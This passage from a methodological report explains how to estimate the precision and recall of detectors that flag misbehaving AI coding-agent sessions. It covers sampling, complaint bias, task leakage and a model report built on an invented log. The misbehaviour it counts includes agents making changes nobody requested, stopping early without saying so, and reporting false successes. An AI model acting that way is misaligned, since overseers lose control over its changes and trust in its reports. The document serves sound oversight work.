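Stratification can make the estimate more precise. If 5% of the high-scoring sessions and 0.1% of the others are bad, the detector has again missed 98. The standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 38, compared with 56 for a simple random sample of 600. The single bad session in the low-scoring stratum still has a large effect, since the estimated recall would have been 60% without it.

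Low-scoring sessions need review too, even though reviewers find little misbehaviour in them, because a detector gives low scores to misbehaviour it can't recognise. In Dubey's tests, for example, a wrong document often left the agent's behaviour unchanged. Leaving out the low-scoring sessions would mean assuming that the detector can recognise every kind of misbehaviour.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also use scores within each stratum. They make items that the classifier is more likely to have got wrong more likely to be sampled, then weight each sampled item to compensate. The method measures how often a classifier is wrong, but it could also estimate the share of unflagged sessions that are bad.

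In these experiments, the gain over random sampling varied widely. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, the mean squared error with 100 labels was about nine times smaller than with random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, using scores without strata did slightly worse than random sampling, while combining the two reduced the error by about 40%. On another set of digits, scores alone worked better than the combination. A team can't know in advance how much its detector's scores will help.

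### Complaints from users

User complaints take less work to review than a random sample, but they can give a very misleading estimate of recall. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, OpenAI says that its monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had reported, as well as others. This is encouraging, but it measures recall only on problems that employees noticed and chose to report.

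Suppose the invented log contains 218 bad sessions, and the detector catches 90 of the 100 where the misbehaviour is obvious and 30 of the 118 where it is subtle. If users complain only about obvious misbehaviour, recall on the complaints will be about 90%, although true recall is 55%. Capture-recapture with users as the second reader would also overestimate recall, because users and the detector tend to find the same sessions.

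The bias would go in the opposite direction if the detector mainly caught problems that users rarely see. In either case, complaints can set an upper limit on recall. If reviewers confirm complaints about 40 unflagged sessions, the detector has missed at least 40, so its recall on this log can't exceed 120/160, or 75%. Complaints can't set a lower limit, because nobody knows how many users saw a problem and didn't report it.

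### Repeated tasks and related sessions

Agents often attempt the same task many times, which can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a team sets its threshold on February's sessions and scores the detector on March's, and both months include a nightly reporting job. The detector may have learned to recognise that job rather than misbehaviour. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test sessions reaches the detector during its development. Advani's detector of false successes scored lower when the test tasks were new to it.

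To measure performance on new tasks, a team has to keep all attempts at a task on the same side of the split. If the detector will only watch the same nightly jobs, a split by date is reasonable, but the result applies only to those jobs.

Exact duplicates are easier to find. The court order on document searches in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018) requires the parties to remove duplicate files before searching and lets them search only the emails that include the rest of a thread. A team could similarly merge an agent's automatic retries, but this changes the unit of counting. An engineer may count ten identical failed retries as one problem, while the users who were waiting may count ten failures.

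Related sessions can also make confidence intervals too narrow, depending on how reviewers draw the sample. If they pick 600 individual sessions at random, the interval is valid for this log even if many sessions share a task. If they pick 150 tasks and read four attempts at each, the 600 sessions carry less information. With $m$ sessions per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between labels on the same task, the effective sample size is roughly

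$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The correlation is 0 if the attempts are unrelated and 1 if they are always all good or all bad. At 0.5, the 600 sessions provide only as much information as 240 independent ones. If none of the 600 were bad, up to 1.25% of the unflagged sessions could still be bad, and recall could be as low as 33%, compared with 55% if all 600 were independent.

Predicting next month's performance is harder, even with a random sample. If one broken nightly job produced 90 of the 120 hits and an engineer fixes it, 30 hits remain among 310 alarms. Precision falls from 30% to about 10%. If none of the missed sessions came from that job, recall falls from 55% to 23%. A report should therefore state how many different tasks the hits came from. The team can estimate a forecast's uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole tasks instead of single sessions.

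### A model report

Medical researchers have a checklist for reporting how well a test works. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), has 30 items, including where the patients came from, how researchers chose the threshold and what they did with unclear results. Most of them also suit a detector of agent misbehaviour. The report below applies some of them to the invented log. In it, 22 of the sessions that reviewers read remain unresolved. The estimates so far counted these as good.

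| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | choosing sessions for an engineer to read the next day |
| Population | all 20,000 sessions of one coding agent, 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Unit | one session; retries count separately |
| Misbehaviour | the agent repeats work without gaining information, makes changes nobody requested, or stops early without saying so |
| Threshold | set on February's sessions to flag 2%, and fixed before March |
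| Overlap with February | 35% of March's sessions repeat a task from February |
| Sessions read | all 400 flagged; a simple random sample of 600 of the 19,600 unflagged |
| Labels | two engineers who did not build the detector, working separately and without seeing its alarms; a third settled disagreements |
| Precision | 30% (95% interval 26% to 35%) |
| Recall | 55% (95% interval 30% to 86%) |
| Source of the hits | 41 different tasks, with at most 9 hits from any one |
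| Claims not supported | that the detector finds most misbehaviour; recall for each type of misbehaviour; performance on new tasks or other agents; any benefit from stopping flagged sessions |

The report also needs the raw counts, so that readers can check the percentages or calculate others:

| | Bad | Good | Unresolved | Not read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 260 | 20 | 0 | 400 |
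| Not flagged | 3 | 595 | 2 | 19,000 | 19,600 |

Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) explain in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* that if the people who decide the true diagnosis know the test result, it can influence them and make the test look more accurate. A reviewer who knows that a session is unflagged may likewise read it less carefully and overlook misbehaviour that the detector missed. The validation procedure in the Broiler Chicken case, described in ACEDS's *TAR protocol rules the roost in re Broiler Chicken*, avoids this by mixing 500 documents marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed. An expert then labels them all without knowing which is which. Reviewers of the agent log could mix the 400 flagged and 600 unflagged sessions in the same way. Snowflake's reviewers couldn't have worked blind, because they read only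 flagged sessions.

Cohen and colleagues also warn against choosing the threshold on the test data, so the report states when the team fixed it.

When some results are unclear, one can calculate a best and a worst case. If all 20 unresolved flagged sessions are bad, precision rises from 30% to 35%. Recall is highest if these 20 are bad and the two unresolved unflagged sessions are good, which gives 140/238, or 59%. In the worst case, the 20 are good and the two are bad. The sample then contains five misses, which represent about 163, and recall falls to 42%. The two unflagged sessions affect recall more than the 20 flagged ones because each represents about 33 sessions. With sampling error included, recall could be anywhere from about 24% to 87%.

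A checklist doesn't guarantee good reporting. According to Bossuyt and colleagues, studies reported on average only 1.4 more items after the first version of STARD appeared in 2003. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension for AI systems, adds items on where the data came from and how people annotated it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. These items would also be useful for agent logs.

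The model report leaves out accuracy because misbehaviour is so rare in this log that never raising an alarm would score 98.9%, higher than the detector's score of about 98.1%. Snowflake mentions an accuracy of 98.2% with fast decision models in the plans for its own detector, but doesn't say which sessions or labels the figure is based on.
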